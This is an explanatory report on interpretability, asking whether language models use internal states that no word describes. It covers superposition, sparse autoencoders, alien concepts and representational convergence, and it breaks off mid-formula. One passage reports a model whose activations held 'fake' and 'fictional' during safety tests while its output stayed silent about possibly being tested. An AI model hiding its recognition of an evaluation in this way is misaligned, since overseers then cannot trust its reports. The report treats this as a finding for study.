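# Internal representations of language models without natural-language counterparts

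## What it means for an internal state to have no word

A language model continues a passage of text by computing a score for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. It computes these scores through many operations on long lists of numbers. Researchers have matched some patterns in those numbers to things people have words for, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, the past tense, and the refusal of a request. Other patterns may match no word, and no phrase short enough to be useful. A model could not name a state of that kind, so its answers about itself would be incomplete even if they were honest.

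In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) describe a strong form of this possibility, in which a model represents and uses distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept. They treat this as an open empirical question and give only hypothetical examples. How models store information determines what would count as a real example.

### Activations, directions and features

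Most language models are transformers, which pass a text through a stack of layers. At each position in the text, the model keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream, which starts out encoding little more than the current token. Each layer computes something from weighted sums of the entries, and some layers also bring in information from other positions. The layer adds its result to the list, so the residual stream at any depth is the starting list plus everything the earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a channel through which the layers communicate. After the last layer, the model multiplies the list by a fixed matrix to get its scores for the next token. An activation is the list at one layer and one position, and its length ranges from a few hundred numbers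 in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

This process involves words only at its input and output. The arithmetic in between doesn't require any number to stand for something people have named. The individual entries of the residual stream also have no special status, because an engineer could rotate the whole list, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and get a model that behaves exactly as before. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are fixed patterns across the entries. An activation can contain more or less of a direction, and researchers measure how much by multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up the products. In the best-known example, each word is represented by a list of numbers, and the list for "king", minus the list for "man", plus the list for "woman", is close to the list for "queen", as it would be if gender were a direction.

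A feature is a property that the model represents and uses, and the usual hypothesis is that models store features as directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions. Counting any function of the input as a feature is too loose, since "cat plus car" would then be as much a feature as "cat" or "car". Counting only properties that people understand is too strict, because a protein-folding network such as AlphaFold might detect a chemical structure that no chemist yet recognises. For this report, the strict definition has the further problem that it rules out any feature that nobody can name. The paper tentatively settles on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a single neuron.

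"Represents and uses" also needs a test. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adopts three criteria from Jacqueline Harding, which can be illustrated with the property of a passage being in French. First, the activations must carry information about the property, so that a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, can tell French passages from others. Second, the model must use that information, so that removing it makes the model worse at its task. Third, it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. If researchers insert the French pattern while the model processes an English passage, the model should become more likely to treat the passage as French.

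None of these criteria involves words. But to train the probe, someone has to sort passages into French and not French, and nobody can sort passages by a property they cannot recognise. Pierucci and colleagues deal with this problem by separating identification from interpretation. Researchers have identified a structure when they can locate it, reproduce the conditions under which it is active, and intervene on it with stable effects. They have interpreted it when they can say what distinction it encodes. A catalogue number can identify a state without indicating what it means, so a labelled state may still have no word.

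### Superposition

Superposition is when a network stores more features than it has dimensions, by giving them directions that overlap slightly. A list of two numbers has room for only two directions at right angles to each other, but it can hold more than two features if their directions overlap.

The toy network in which Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this compresses a list of feature values x into a shorter list h = Wx, then estimates x as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Each column of W is one feature's direction, b is an adjustable offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. One arrangement such networks can learn is a triangle, which is small enough to work through by hand. Its three feature directions have length 1 and lie 120 degrees apart in the plane: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The overlap (dot product) between any two is cos 120° = −0.5. In this example, the offset is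 zero.

| Features active, each at strength 1 | Activation | Raw readouts of features 1, 2, 3 | Readouts after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature active, the overlap produces two false readings of −0.5, which ReLU sets to zero, so the recovery is perfect. With two active, each subtracts half a unit from the other, so both come out at half their true strength. With all three active, they cancel completely. The activation in the middle row, (0.5, 0.87), could also come from features 1 and 2 at strength 2 together with feature 3 at strength 1. Someone who sees only the two numbers cannot tell these cases apart without assuming that few features are active at a time and that weak combinations are more likely than strong ones.

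The scheme works well when features are rare. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes alternating interference, where one feature is present and the network must distinguish it from another, from simultaneous interference, where both are present. For independent features that are each active with probability p, the chance of alternating interference is proportional to p, and the chance of simultaneous interference is proportional to p². If each feature is active at one position in a hundred, a given pair is active together at one in ten thousand, so the damage in the second row of the table rarely occurs.

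Elhage and colleagues observed the effect of rarity by training a network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbours in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart and overlap by about +0.31. ReLU alone does not remove this overlap, so the network needs a negative offset to push the resulting values below zero. This is why *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) treats positive overlap as the harmful kind.

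The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that it is uncertain how far their toy results carry over to real language models. If they do, a model with several thousand dimensions could hold many times that number of features, and no single entry of an activation would reveal any of them. A badly chosen direction can also mix two ordinary features, like the "cat plus car" above, and researchers could mistake the mixture for a state that no language has a word for.

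### Machine concepts, human concepts and the distance between them

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) reproduce Been Kim's 2022 diagram of two overlapping sets, the concepts machines have (M) and the concepts humans have (H). M ∩ H contains the concepts both have, H − M those only humans have, and M − H those only machines have. Their example for M − H is whatever pattern lay behind the 37th move of the Go program AlphaGo in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised top players. They also doubt that the concepts in the overlap match exactly. Researchers found a neuron that tracked the sentiment of a text fairly well, and Hewitt and colleagues would call what it tracks "sentiment" with a subscript M, as a reminder that it probably differs from the human concept in systematic ways, so a state may have a word that fits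 it only roughly.

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, counts a concept as human, and so inside H, if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. On that definition, H changes over time. "Smartphone", for example, was not a human concept a hundred years ago. A concept also doesn't need its own word to be in H. Russian has separate words for lighter and darker blue where English has one, but English speakers can still express the distinction with phrases like "light blue".

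Like light blue, many features in language models have no single English word but can be described by a phrase. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) extracted features from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rebuild activations from a few active entries in a large learned dictionary. One feature responds to trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and even wormholes. "Transit infrastructure" roughly describes it, though the feature also responds weakly to mechanical instructions about which holes to put parts through.

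Some properties are even further from having a word, and people can state them only at length or in mathematics. Pierucci and colleagues imagine a state that raises the probability that the first and fifteenth words of a passage both contain the letter "a". This regularity seems pointless to a human reader, but one sentence describes it completely. They also imagine a state that tracks a joint relation between clause depth, position in the text, punctuation and length. No grammatical term describes that relation, though a formula might. Hewitt and colleagues grant that any concept may have a description in ordinary language, if a long and cumbersome one, but they argue that relying on long descriptions is limiting. People without the word "house" would have to describe a house each time they meant one, and could not go on to form "houseboat".

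People can learn to apply some concepts from examples without being able to define them. Hewitt and colleagues cite Schut and colleagues (2023), who found new chess concepts in AlphaZero, a superhuman chess program, and taught them to four top grandmasters. The result shows that machine concepts of this kind exist, but not that language models have them, because AlphaZero is not a language model. By Freiesleben's definition, such a concept has entered H once a grandmaster can use it and discuss it with a colleague.

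Alien concepts are at the far end. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write C_M for the concepts a machine understands and C_H for those a human interpreter understands. Some concepts in C_M but outside C_H become understandable with effort, translation or a good explanation. Alien concepts play a causal role in the model's computation but are "effectively untranslatable" into human terms. Hewitt and colleagues call the chess concepts "alien, but learnable", a weaker use of the word, since the strict sense excludes anything a person can learn. Pierucci and colleagues imagine a state that comes closer to the strict sense. Activating it makes the model's computations on unrelated inputs converge on one region of activation space, and no known property of the inputs explains which of them belong there. Translating a concept proves that it was not alien, but repeated failure cannot prove that it is, because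 a concept nobody can translate looks just like one nobody has translated yet.

A state without words is an internal state that the model uses and that no existing word or short description adequately captures. An alien concept, the joint grammatical relation and a concept that people can learn only from examples all qualify, but the transit feature does not. How short the description must be is a matter of judgement. Pierucci and colleagues face the same difficulty with their term "xeno-representation". They define it as a distinction in the model with no adequate human counterpart, but one of their examples is a regularity that they say people could describe completely.

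### Having a word and having access to it

Whether a state has a word depends on human language, while whether a model can connect the state to that word depends on how the model computes. Discussions often confuse the two because a missing word and a missing connection both leave the state unreported. Here, a model has access to a state if the state can cause the model to give a fitting answer when asked. This gives four cases, since a state may or may not have a word and the model may or may not have access to it.

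In the ordinary case, an internal state has a corresponding word. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes experiments in which researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, a direction associated with "soccer" was strong in the activation, and the model answered "Soccer". When the researchers swapped that direction for the one associated with "rugby", the model answered "Rugby", which shows that its choice of word depends on the state.

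A word for an internal state can also exist without the model having access to it. The same researchers gave the model a passage that led up to an adjective and asked it to predict the next word. It predicted "unacceptable", so it was clearly using information about the part of speech. Yet "adjective" was not among the words that its activations disposed it to produce. When the researchers asked for the part of speech instead, "adjective" did appear among those words, and the model answered correctly. This gap was temporary because the question gave the model access, whereas a lasting gap would remain whatever the model was asked.

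A model may have access to an internal state that has no word. In the task used in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, 2025), the model sees a series of sentences, each with a label that depends on where the activation for that sentence falls along a chosen direction, and it learns to supply such labels itself. The direction need not have a name, so a model could answer "1" or "0" correctly for a state that nobody can describe. A correct label does not prove that the model used its activation to answer, however, because it may be able to infer the label from the sentence alone. Pierucci and colleagues add that a model with complete access could also report which inputs activate the state, which other states resemble it, and what changes when someone manipulates it. Such a report could be accurate without translating the state into words.

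Finally, a state can lack both an English term and any way for the model to report it. Ji-An found that the directions models could report on occupy a space of far fewer dimensions than the activations. Suppose the model's use of commas depends on the joint relation between clause depth, position, punctuation and length, and that this relation lies outside that space. English has no term for the relation, and the model could not learn to report it from any number of labelled examples.

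That last combination may be more common than expected by chance. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports that a model's success at reporting a direction depends partly on how interpretable the direction is and how much of the variation in activations it accounts for. Models would then tend to report badly on directions that have no good description, and a failed report would not show whether the model lacked a word for the direction or access to it.

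A model can also withhold a state from its text when it has both the word for the state and access to it. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) describes a way to check whether a model represents a concept while suppressing it in its text. In the safety tests in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the model's activations when its output did not mention that it might be in a test. Training a model to be more candid could reveal omissions like these, but it would not supply a word for a state that has none.

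## Reasons to expect states without words, and reasons to doubt them

Several arguments about states without words are older than language models and often concerned other subjects, such as human intuition or the translation of foreign languages. Their conclusions also differ in strength. It is fairly easy to argue that people currently have no word for some state, but much harder to argue that no description could ever capture it, and evidence for the first claim can be mistaken for evidence for the second.

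### Units below the level of concepts

When Paul Smolensky published "On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism" in 1988, many AI researchers still built programs out of symbols that stood for concepts such as "cup" or "dog". Smolensky thought neural networks were a better model of intuitive abilities like perception and fluent speech, which people exercise without consciously following rules. His argument goes roughly as follows:

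1. In such a network, a human concept corresponds to a pattern across many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns.
2. The exact laws of the network apply to the units, at what Smolensky called the subconceptual level.
3. Laws stated in terms of concepts are only approximations, much as Newton's laws approximate quantum mechanics.
4. So a complete and precise account of the network must use terms below the level of human concepts.

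The premises fit language models well, but the conclusion is about the precision of a description, and an imprecise description doesn't imply a missing concept. When Uranus drifted from its predicted path, astronomers looked for an unseen planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. Mercury drifted too, but the planet they proposed to explain it did not exist, and the drift was due to a slight error in Newton's law. When a description in human concepts mispredicts a model, the cause may be an unnamed state, or the description may be slightly wrong everywhere.

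Smolensky's best-known example also shows that small pieces of a representation can be described in words. In an exchange with Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, he took a pattern for a cup with coffee and subtracted the pattern for an empty cup. The remainder included a hot liquid, a burnt smell, and a brown liquid touching porcelain. Each of these can be described in a phrase, though none is the concept "coffee".

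### The argument from superposition

Superposition suggests that some features lack a word, because a model may store many more features than it has dimensions, while a language has a limited stock of words. Dictionary sizes appear to support this argument. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, observes that the largest dictionary Templeton and colleagues trained has 34 million features, well above the number of words in the lexicon.

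This shows that features outnumber single words, but that is little reason to expect features that language can't describe, because people combine words. A vocabulary of 100,000 words yields ten billion two-word sequences. Most are useless, but some, such as "light blue", are useful, and longer phrases add far more.

Whether features' directions overlap has no bearing on whether words exist for the features. One feature might respond to salt and another to roofs, and those descriptions would be the same whether their directions overlapped or were at right angles. Elhage and colleagues describe superposition as a way for a small network to simulate a larger one in which every feature has its own unit. The larger network would have the same features without any overlap, so a feature with no word in the small network would have none in the larger one either.

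Superposition makes states harder to find. A badly chosen direction can blend ordinary features, so we should expect many apparent states without words in any model that uses superposition, even one that has no real ones.

### What training rewards

The argument from the training objective is stronger. It assumes that training favours any feature that improves prediction, that some of these features match no human concept, and that training does not remove a feature merely because people cannot understand it. Human concepts are under a different pressure, since a concept that nobody can communicate is of little use in conversation.

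Freiesleben illustrates the second premise with a network that distinguishes sweaters from shoes. The network could use shape, cues like pleats and shoelaces, or a texture typical of sweaters that people do not rely on. He cites Ilyas and colleagues (2019), who found that image classifiers learn features of this last kind and that these features also help classify new images. This would explain why noise too faint for a person to see can make a classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon. Freiesleben speculates that the useful predictive concepts people don't use probably outnumber the ones they do.

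Even if models use features that people do not, people may still be able to describe them, and "a texture typical of sweaters" is one such description. Freiesleben reports that it remains open whether people could in principle understand these features. His evidence also comes mostly from image classifiers, which learn from pixels, whereas language models learn mostly from text written by people.

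Language models learn from text that people wrote using their own concepts, which is a reason to doubt that the models have states without words. A model predicts text better if it tracks what led the writer to choose each word, so training should push it toward human concepts. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) offer some support in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, where they reproduced a finding by Abdou and colleagues about colour. Models trained only on text represented colours with distances between them that closely match human perception, having learned this from how people write about colours.

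Text contains patterns that its writers never noticed. In the 1960s, the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace attributed disputed essays in *The Federalist Papers* to James Madison, partly from the rates of ordinary words such as "upon". Madison was presumably unaware of how often he used "upon", but tracking that rate would help a model predict his next word, as would tracking thousands of similar patterns and combinations of them. The patterns Mosteller and Wallace used are easy to put into words because they looked for simple ones. Training on human text therefore makes a language model likely to learn human concepts, but it may also learn others.

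### Machine concepts and alien content

Hewitt and colleagues explicitly take it as a premise that humans and machines conceptualise the world differently. Besides the Go and chess examples, they point out that changing one meaningless word in a prompt can drastically change a model's response, and that nobody yet knows how to reason about this effect. They also expect the gap to widen as machines become superhuman, because those machines will do things that people do not yet know how to do.

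Superhuman performance does not by itself show that a model uses concepts people lack. A pocket calculator multiplies better than any person without using such concepts. Superhuman performance can also come from speed, memory, or applying familiar concepts more consistently. Even if a model's concept differs from ours, we may still be able to describe it. For example, a model's version of sentiment might turn out to be "sentiment, but ignoring sarcasm". The argument makes states without words more likely, but establishing that they exist requires evidence about particular states.

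In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever ask what would give a machine's states meaning. The book opens with Lucie, whose bank rejects her mortgage application because a neural network gave her a credit score of 550. She points to a neuron in the middle of the network, whose output begins with 13,483, and asks what that number means. The bank replies that no point in the network means anything by itself. Cappelen and Dever respond that looking inside a human skull wouldn't reveal much more, and that many theories of human meaning look elsewhere, for example at how people use words and what caused them to.

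In later work they consider whether the meaning might be one that people don't have. *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (Cappelen and Dever, 2024) can be condensed into this argument:

1. What a system's states mean depends on facts about its history, construction and use.
2. These facts are very different for AI systems and for people.
3. Nothing guarantees that such different facts will produce meanings that people already have.
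4. So AI systems could have alien content.

They imagine a system that searches medical records, weather data and traffic logs to find out why lifespans in a community are falling. It identifies a crucial factor and points to some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system. The factor might be an undiscovered disease, which would need only a new name. It might also fit no category such as "disease" or "violence", and then people would struggle even to work out what kind of thing they were looking for. This system still sorts things into groups, but a map-making system that kept redesigning its own maps might end up with representations that contain nothing like a noun or a predicate. Fluent English would not rule this out, since a system could use English words to express contents of its own.

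If meanings can be this strange, it is hard to say why they count as meanings. Cappelen and Dever raise this problem themselves, with the example of a man who insists that his pet rock is saying that it's snowing. When a friend objects that the rock has no beliefs, intentions or language, the man answers that meaning works differently for rocks and depends on where their quartz crystals are. Cappelen and Dever agree that this is unconvincing, and that anyone who proposes an alien kind of meaning must explain why it functions as meaning. Harding's criteria go some way toward explaining this for language models, because they require a state to carry information, affect what the model does and be capable of being wrong, which is more than the quartz crystals do.

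The argument establishes a possibility, which is all Cappelen and Dever claim for it. They also think people could cope with alien content. One way is to map it to human content that plays a similar role, as one can map "ouch" to "I am in pain", although the two don't mean the same thing. Another is to adopt the content by deferring to the machine. People could stipulate that "gloobish" means "has the feature that the system picks out when its red light flashes". That would give them a word without improving their understanding. For "gloobish" to mean the feature itself, people would have to stand in the right relation to the system, and nobody knows what that relation is.

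### Natural abstractions and converging models

The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth set out in 2021, gives a reason to expect the opposite:

1. In most physical systems, only a small part of the detail affects anything far away, so a short summary captures nearly everything relevant.
2. The concepts people use in everyday thought and language are summaries of this kind.
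3. A wide variety of learning systems will find approximately the same summaries.
4. So the concepts of a capable model will mostly be ones that people have.

The standard example is a gas. It contains an enormous number of molecules, but a distant observer can learn almost everything that matters from its temperature, pressure and a few other quantities. The second premise is the doubtful one, because even if people's concepts are natural summaries, people may not have found all such summaries. Entropy is also a useful summary of a gas, and it had no name until Rudolf Clausius coined one in 1865. A machine that had found it in 1800 would have had a state without words, but one that people could have come to understand.

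Researchers have made many measurements to test the third premise. Huh and colleagues argue that neural networks trained on different data, including text and images, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They give three reasons: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and networks favour simple solutions, which narrows the choice further.

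They also derive convergence in an idealised world. Some models learn by judging whether two observations occurred close together. Under mild conditions, the best such model gives observations a and b a similarity (dot product) equal, up to a constant, to

log [P(a | b) / P(a)],

where P(a | b) is the probability of observing a near b, and P(a) is its overall probability. If two things occur together eight times as often as chance would predict, their similarity is log 8 plus the constant. Now suppose that each event in the world corresponds to exactly one image and exactly one text. The two kinds of data then have the same co-occurrence probabilities, so a model of images and a model of text will learn the same similarities.

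Real texts and images don't correspond one to one, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge. No picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and a description of a total eclipse omits much of what it is like to watch one. To measure how far real models agree, they took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, found each item's ten nearest neighbours in an image model and in a language model, and counted how many the two lists shared. Better language models agreed more with image models, but the overlap reached only 1.6 neighbours in ten, compared with about 0.1 expected by chance.

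Later work has narrowed the claim. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show that some common similarity scores rise with the width of the models even when their activations are unrelated, and that reporting the best match among all pairs of layers inflates the scores of deeper models. They corrected for both effects by repeatedly shuffling the pairs of images and captions to measure the scores produced by chance. After the correction, the correlation between similarity and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one widely used global measure but stayed near 0.85 on the nearest-neighbour measure. This suggests that models' representations increasingly match in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart the items are.

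Even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out that with only 1,024 items, two models may share a nearest neighbour because the collection contains nothing closer. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In the larger collection, a car's nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose for an image model, but a caption about the same make for a language model. The models' neighbours still matched in broad category.

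How much these results count against convergence depends on what convergence means. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for it overwhelming, but notes that similarity is linked to performance only under the nearest-neighbour measure. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) treats shared relations and shared distances as separate questions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) objects that the hypothesis is neither true nor false until someone specifies which differences between models to ignore. Nearly all models match on a small sample if any linear transformation is allowed before the comparison, but models of different sizes generally can't match if their distances must agree exactly.

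A more basic difficulty is that none of these measurements involves human vocabulary. Two models could converge on a state that no person has ever described. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that without a criterion for what a state represents, similarity between models may reflect mere correlation. Huh and colleagues suggest that models might converge on human-like representations partly because researchers set out to imitate people. Convergence on broad categories does make it likely that models share many concepts with people, but it is much weaker evidence about finer structure, where a state without words would be easier to miss.

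### Whether whatever can be meant can be said

Some philosophers of language have held that language can express anything meaningful. In *Speech Acts* (1969), John Searle defended the principle that whatever can be meant can be said. If a language has no exact expression for what a speaker means, speakers can in principle add one. Jerrold Katz held the stronger view that every proposition is already the meaning of some sentence in every natural language. If a model's states have meanings, one might conclude from these views that all of them can be put into words.

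Searle's principle is about what speakers mean, and it is doubtful that anyone means anything by an activation in a model's middle layers. The principle also allows people to extend their language, so a state could lack a word today without contradicting it. Katz's view rules out propositions that English cannot express, but it does not limit how long the sentence can be. A state whose only accurate description ran to forty pages would be consistent with his view and would still be a state without words. Hewitt and colleagues give a modest human example in the Korean word "jeong", an affection that develops only over time and can mix love with hate. English speakers can explain it at length, but "affection" does not fully capture it.

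Donald Davidson's "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974) challenges the idea of an untranslatable language. Davidson held that a different conceptual scheme would require a language that cannot be translated into ours. He argued that we have to regard an activity's sentences as largely true to treat it as a language, and that our understanding of truth in another language depends on translating it into our own. So nothing could count as evidence that an activity was both a language and untranslatable. Partial differences between conceptual schemes are also hard to establish. If a ketch sails past and a companion with good eyesight says "Look at that handsome yawl", the most sensible conclusion is that he uses "yawl" for what we call a ketch. We work out what he means and what he believes at the same time, and no clear line separates a difference in concepts from a difference in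 opinions.

Cappelen and Dever reply first that an interpreter might recognise that aliens were sorting objects intelligently and still find no human category that matches their sorting. Their more important reply is that Davidson's method works by attributing beliefs and desires, and an AI system may have neither. The method would then give no result, but that would not show that there is nothing to translate.

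Activations are also not sentences, and researchers can identify a state by its causes and effects without first deciding whether it is true. But it can still be unclear which concept the state represents. Suppose a feature responds to most positive film reviews and also to some lukewarm ones. The model may represent positive sentiment with some mistakes, or it may correctly represent something slightly different. The list of reviews alone is not enough to tell which. A researcher who claims to have found a new concept has to explain why it is not an old one that the model applies badly.

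### Explanatory optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi state the hopeful position as a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, the conjecture is that humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, and in its weak form, most of it. If the conjecture is right, few or no alien concepts would be vital to a model's behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi assume that people would have plenty of time, good explanations, and aids to memory and thought.

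They acknowledge that they offer no argument that the conjecture is true. They argue that interpretability research depends on it, since researchers could hardly explain a model if most of its concepts were beyond them. That is a reason to hope the conjecture is true, but it isn't evidence. The closest thing to support is an analogy from the physicist David Deutsch. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, so perhaps any sufficiently general mind can understand any other. But simulating is easier than understanding. A person with enough patience and paper could carry out every multiplication in a language model and get its next token without understanding why the model produced it.

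Even the strong form allows for states without words. If it is true, people could come to understand whatever is important, but they might need new words and years of study. Only alien concepts that matter to what the model does would count against it.

### Whether a feature has a meaning by itself

Both sides have so far assumed that a feature has a meaning, and that people either have a word for it or don't. Grindrod questions a natural version of this assumption, that SAE features are basic parts that combine to form word meanings, as "royal" and "masculine" might combine in "king". He defends the holistic view that a word's meaning in a language model consists in its relations to other words, above all in which words are close to it.

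An SAE can rebuild an activation by adding features together, which seems to show that the features are parts of the activation. Grindrod replies with an analogy. Suppose someone prints every English word on its own sheet of paper and cuts each sheet into ten vertical strips. Many strips would be identical, so one could rebuild the words from a smaller set. The strips would be real parts of the printed words, but studying them would not help anyone learn what the words mean.

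He admits that many features are easier to interpret than strips of paper. When he looked at the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby Dick*, he found four main features, which responded to forms of "grow", words ending in "-ing", words that predict "me" or "myself", and verbs about the body. These do describe the word's role in the sentence, but mostly through the first feature, which is hardly more basic than the word itself. Training an SAE also rewards using fewer features at a time, which can produce odd categories such as "women's names other than Lily". He concludes that features are meaningful units on a par with words, and that they too belong to a network of similarities.

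A direction may also have no word because it has no meaning, a possibility neither side has considered. Between any two directions there are infinitely many others, and Grindrod doubts that a meaningful feature lies halfway between the one for salt and the one for air conditioning. His evidence is intuition about human meanings, which an alien concept would violate, so his doubt can't settle the matter. It does show that a researcher must establish that the model uses a direction before asking what the direction means. If holism is right, a feature's neighbours may be a better guide to its meaning than any label. The best description available might be, for example, "somewhere between regret and apology, but closer to apology".

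### What each side predicts

The two sides disagree about how much of a model's behaviour depends on the features that lack good descriptions. Counting those features can't settle this, because someone who expects states without words can accept that most features have good descriptions, and an explanatory optimist can accept that many have none. Suppose that researchers fail to describe 300 of a model's 1,000 features. If removing those 300 barely affects the model's predictions, the weak form of explanatory optimism can still be defended. If the model loses half its abilities, the conjecture is hard to defend, unless people can learn what the 300 features represent.

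If states without words are common and important, some directions should remain hard to describe even after researchers improve their methods. These directions should have stable effects and reappear when someone repeats the analysis from scratch. On Hewitt and colleagues' view, they should also become more important as models overtake people, particularly in the tasks where people are furthest behind.

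If the sceptics are right, closer study should rule out most of these cases. Some directions will turn out to be blends of features with ordinary names, and others will have no effect when researchers change them. People should be able to learn most of the remaining concepts from examples. The convergence hypothesis also predicts that separately trained models will share their important features, and the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that these features will mostly match human categories.

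If Grindrod is right about holism, descriptions that place a feature among its neighbours should predict its behaviour better than descriptions of the feature alone. Smolensky's argument, if correct, implies that some error will remain even after every feature has a good description, and that this error will be spread across the whole computation rather than traceable to any single state.

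## Extracting features and testing descriptions of them

Researchers looking for internal states that have no words need a list of features that nobody chose in advance. Sparse autoencoders can provide one because, unlike probes, they need no labelled examples. Researchers then try to describe each feature, and the ones they fail to describe become candidates for states without words.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

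An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. Given an activation x, the encoder computes a strength for every entry in the dictionary:

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

The decoder adds up the entries' directions, each multiplied by its strength, to estimate the activation:

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one SAE feature, and the b terms are adjustable offsets. An SAE feature fires wherever its strength is above zero. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, training adjusts the matrices and offsets to minimise the average of

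‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

where dᵢ is the direction of SAE feature i. The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the activation and the estimate. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the entries that fire, and λ sets how much it counts. The factor ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the direction, closes a loophole. Without it, training could reduce the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

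In the earlier triangle example, two combinations of features gave the same activation. Their strengths add up to 2 in one combination and 5 in the other, so the penalties are 2λ and 5λ. Training favours the combination with the smaller penalty, which leaves out the third feature. If the model was using all three features, the SAE's decomposition would be wrong.

More powerful algorithms can separate overlapping directions better than a single encoding step can. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) chose the single step partly because a stronger algorithm might recover features that the model itself cannot access.

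Training an SAE requires choosing how many entries should fire at once. A smaller λ improves the reconstruction but makes each activation a sum of more parts. Newer designs control the number of active entries more directly. TopK SAEs keep only the k strongest entries, while JumpReLU SAEs set an entry to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold, and penalise the number of active entries instead of their total strength. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained JumpReLU SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3 models with targets of 80 and 160 active entries. The higher target barely changed the variance explained, but the model generally performed better when run on the reconstructions.

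The size of the dictionary matters at least as much. Typical SAEs have between 16,384 and 262,144 entries, according to *DECODE* (2026), far fewer than Templeton and colleagues' largest. Larger dictionaries include rarer concepts and finer distinctions. Templeton and colleagues' dictionary of one million entries had one for San Francisco, which became two in the dictionary of four million and eleven in the largest. They estimate that a concept appearing once in a billion tokens would get its own entry only in a dictionary with about a billion working entries. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found entries for only about 60%. The model may represent the others by combining features, just as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together specify New York City.

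A small dictionary may therefore lack an entry for a rare state that no word describes, while a large one may split an ordinary feature into pieces too fine to have names. The share of entries that people can describe thus depends partly on the dictionary size the researchers chose.

### Writing and scoring a description

Nobody can inspect a hundred thousand SAE features by hand, so researchers have language models do it. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a widely used version of the procedure, which has three steps:

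1. Run the model on a large body of text and record where each SAE feature fires. They used ten million tokens.
2. Show a language model some passages in which the SAE feature fires, with the active tokens marked, and ask for a short description. They showed Llama 3.1 70B forty passages of 32 tokens each.
3. Give the description to a language model acting as scorer, and ask it to predict where the SAE feature fires in other passages.

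The description depends on which passages are chosen in the second step. Passages with the strongest activations lead to concise descriptions that often fail on weaker activations. A sample from the whole range of activations covers more cases but can lead to descriptions too broad to be useful. The passages are also too short to show patterns that extend over longer text, and Paulo and colleagues expect their procedure to poorly describe SAE features that respond to such patterns.

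In the original scoring method, the scorer predicts how strongly the SAE feature fires at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true strengths. This takes a lot of compute, so Paulo and colleagues introduced tests that take less. In detection, the scorer judges whether the feature fires anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, the scorer sees passages with some tokens highlighted and judges whether the feature fires on those tokens. For the embedding score, a small network converts the description and the passages into lists of numbers. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen passage that activates the feature lies closer to the description than a randomly chosen passage that doesn't.

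*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) writes a detection-style score as

(1/M) Σ 1[ŷₘ = yₘ],

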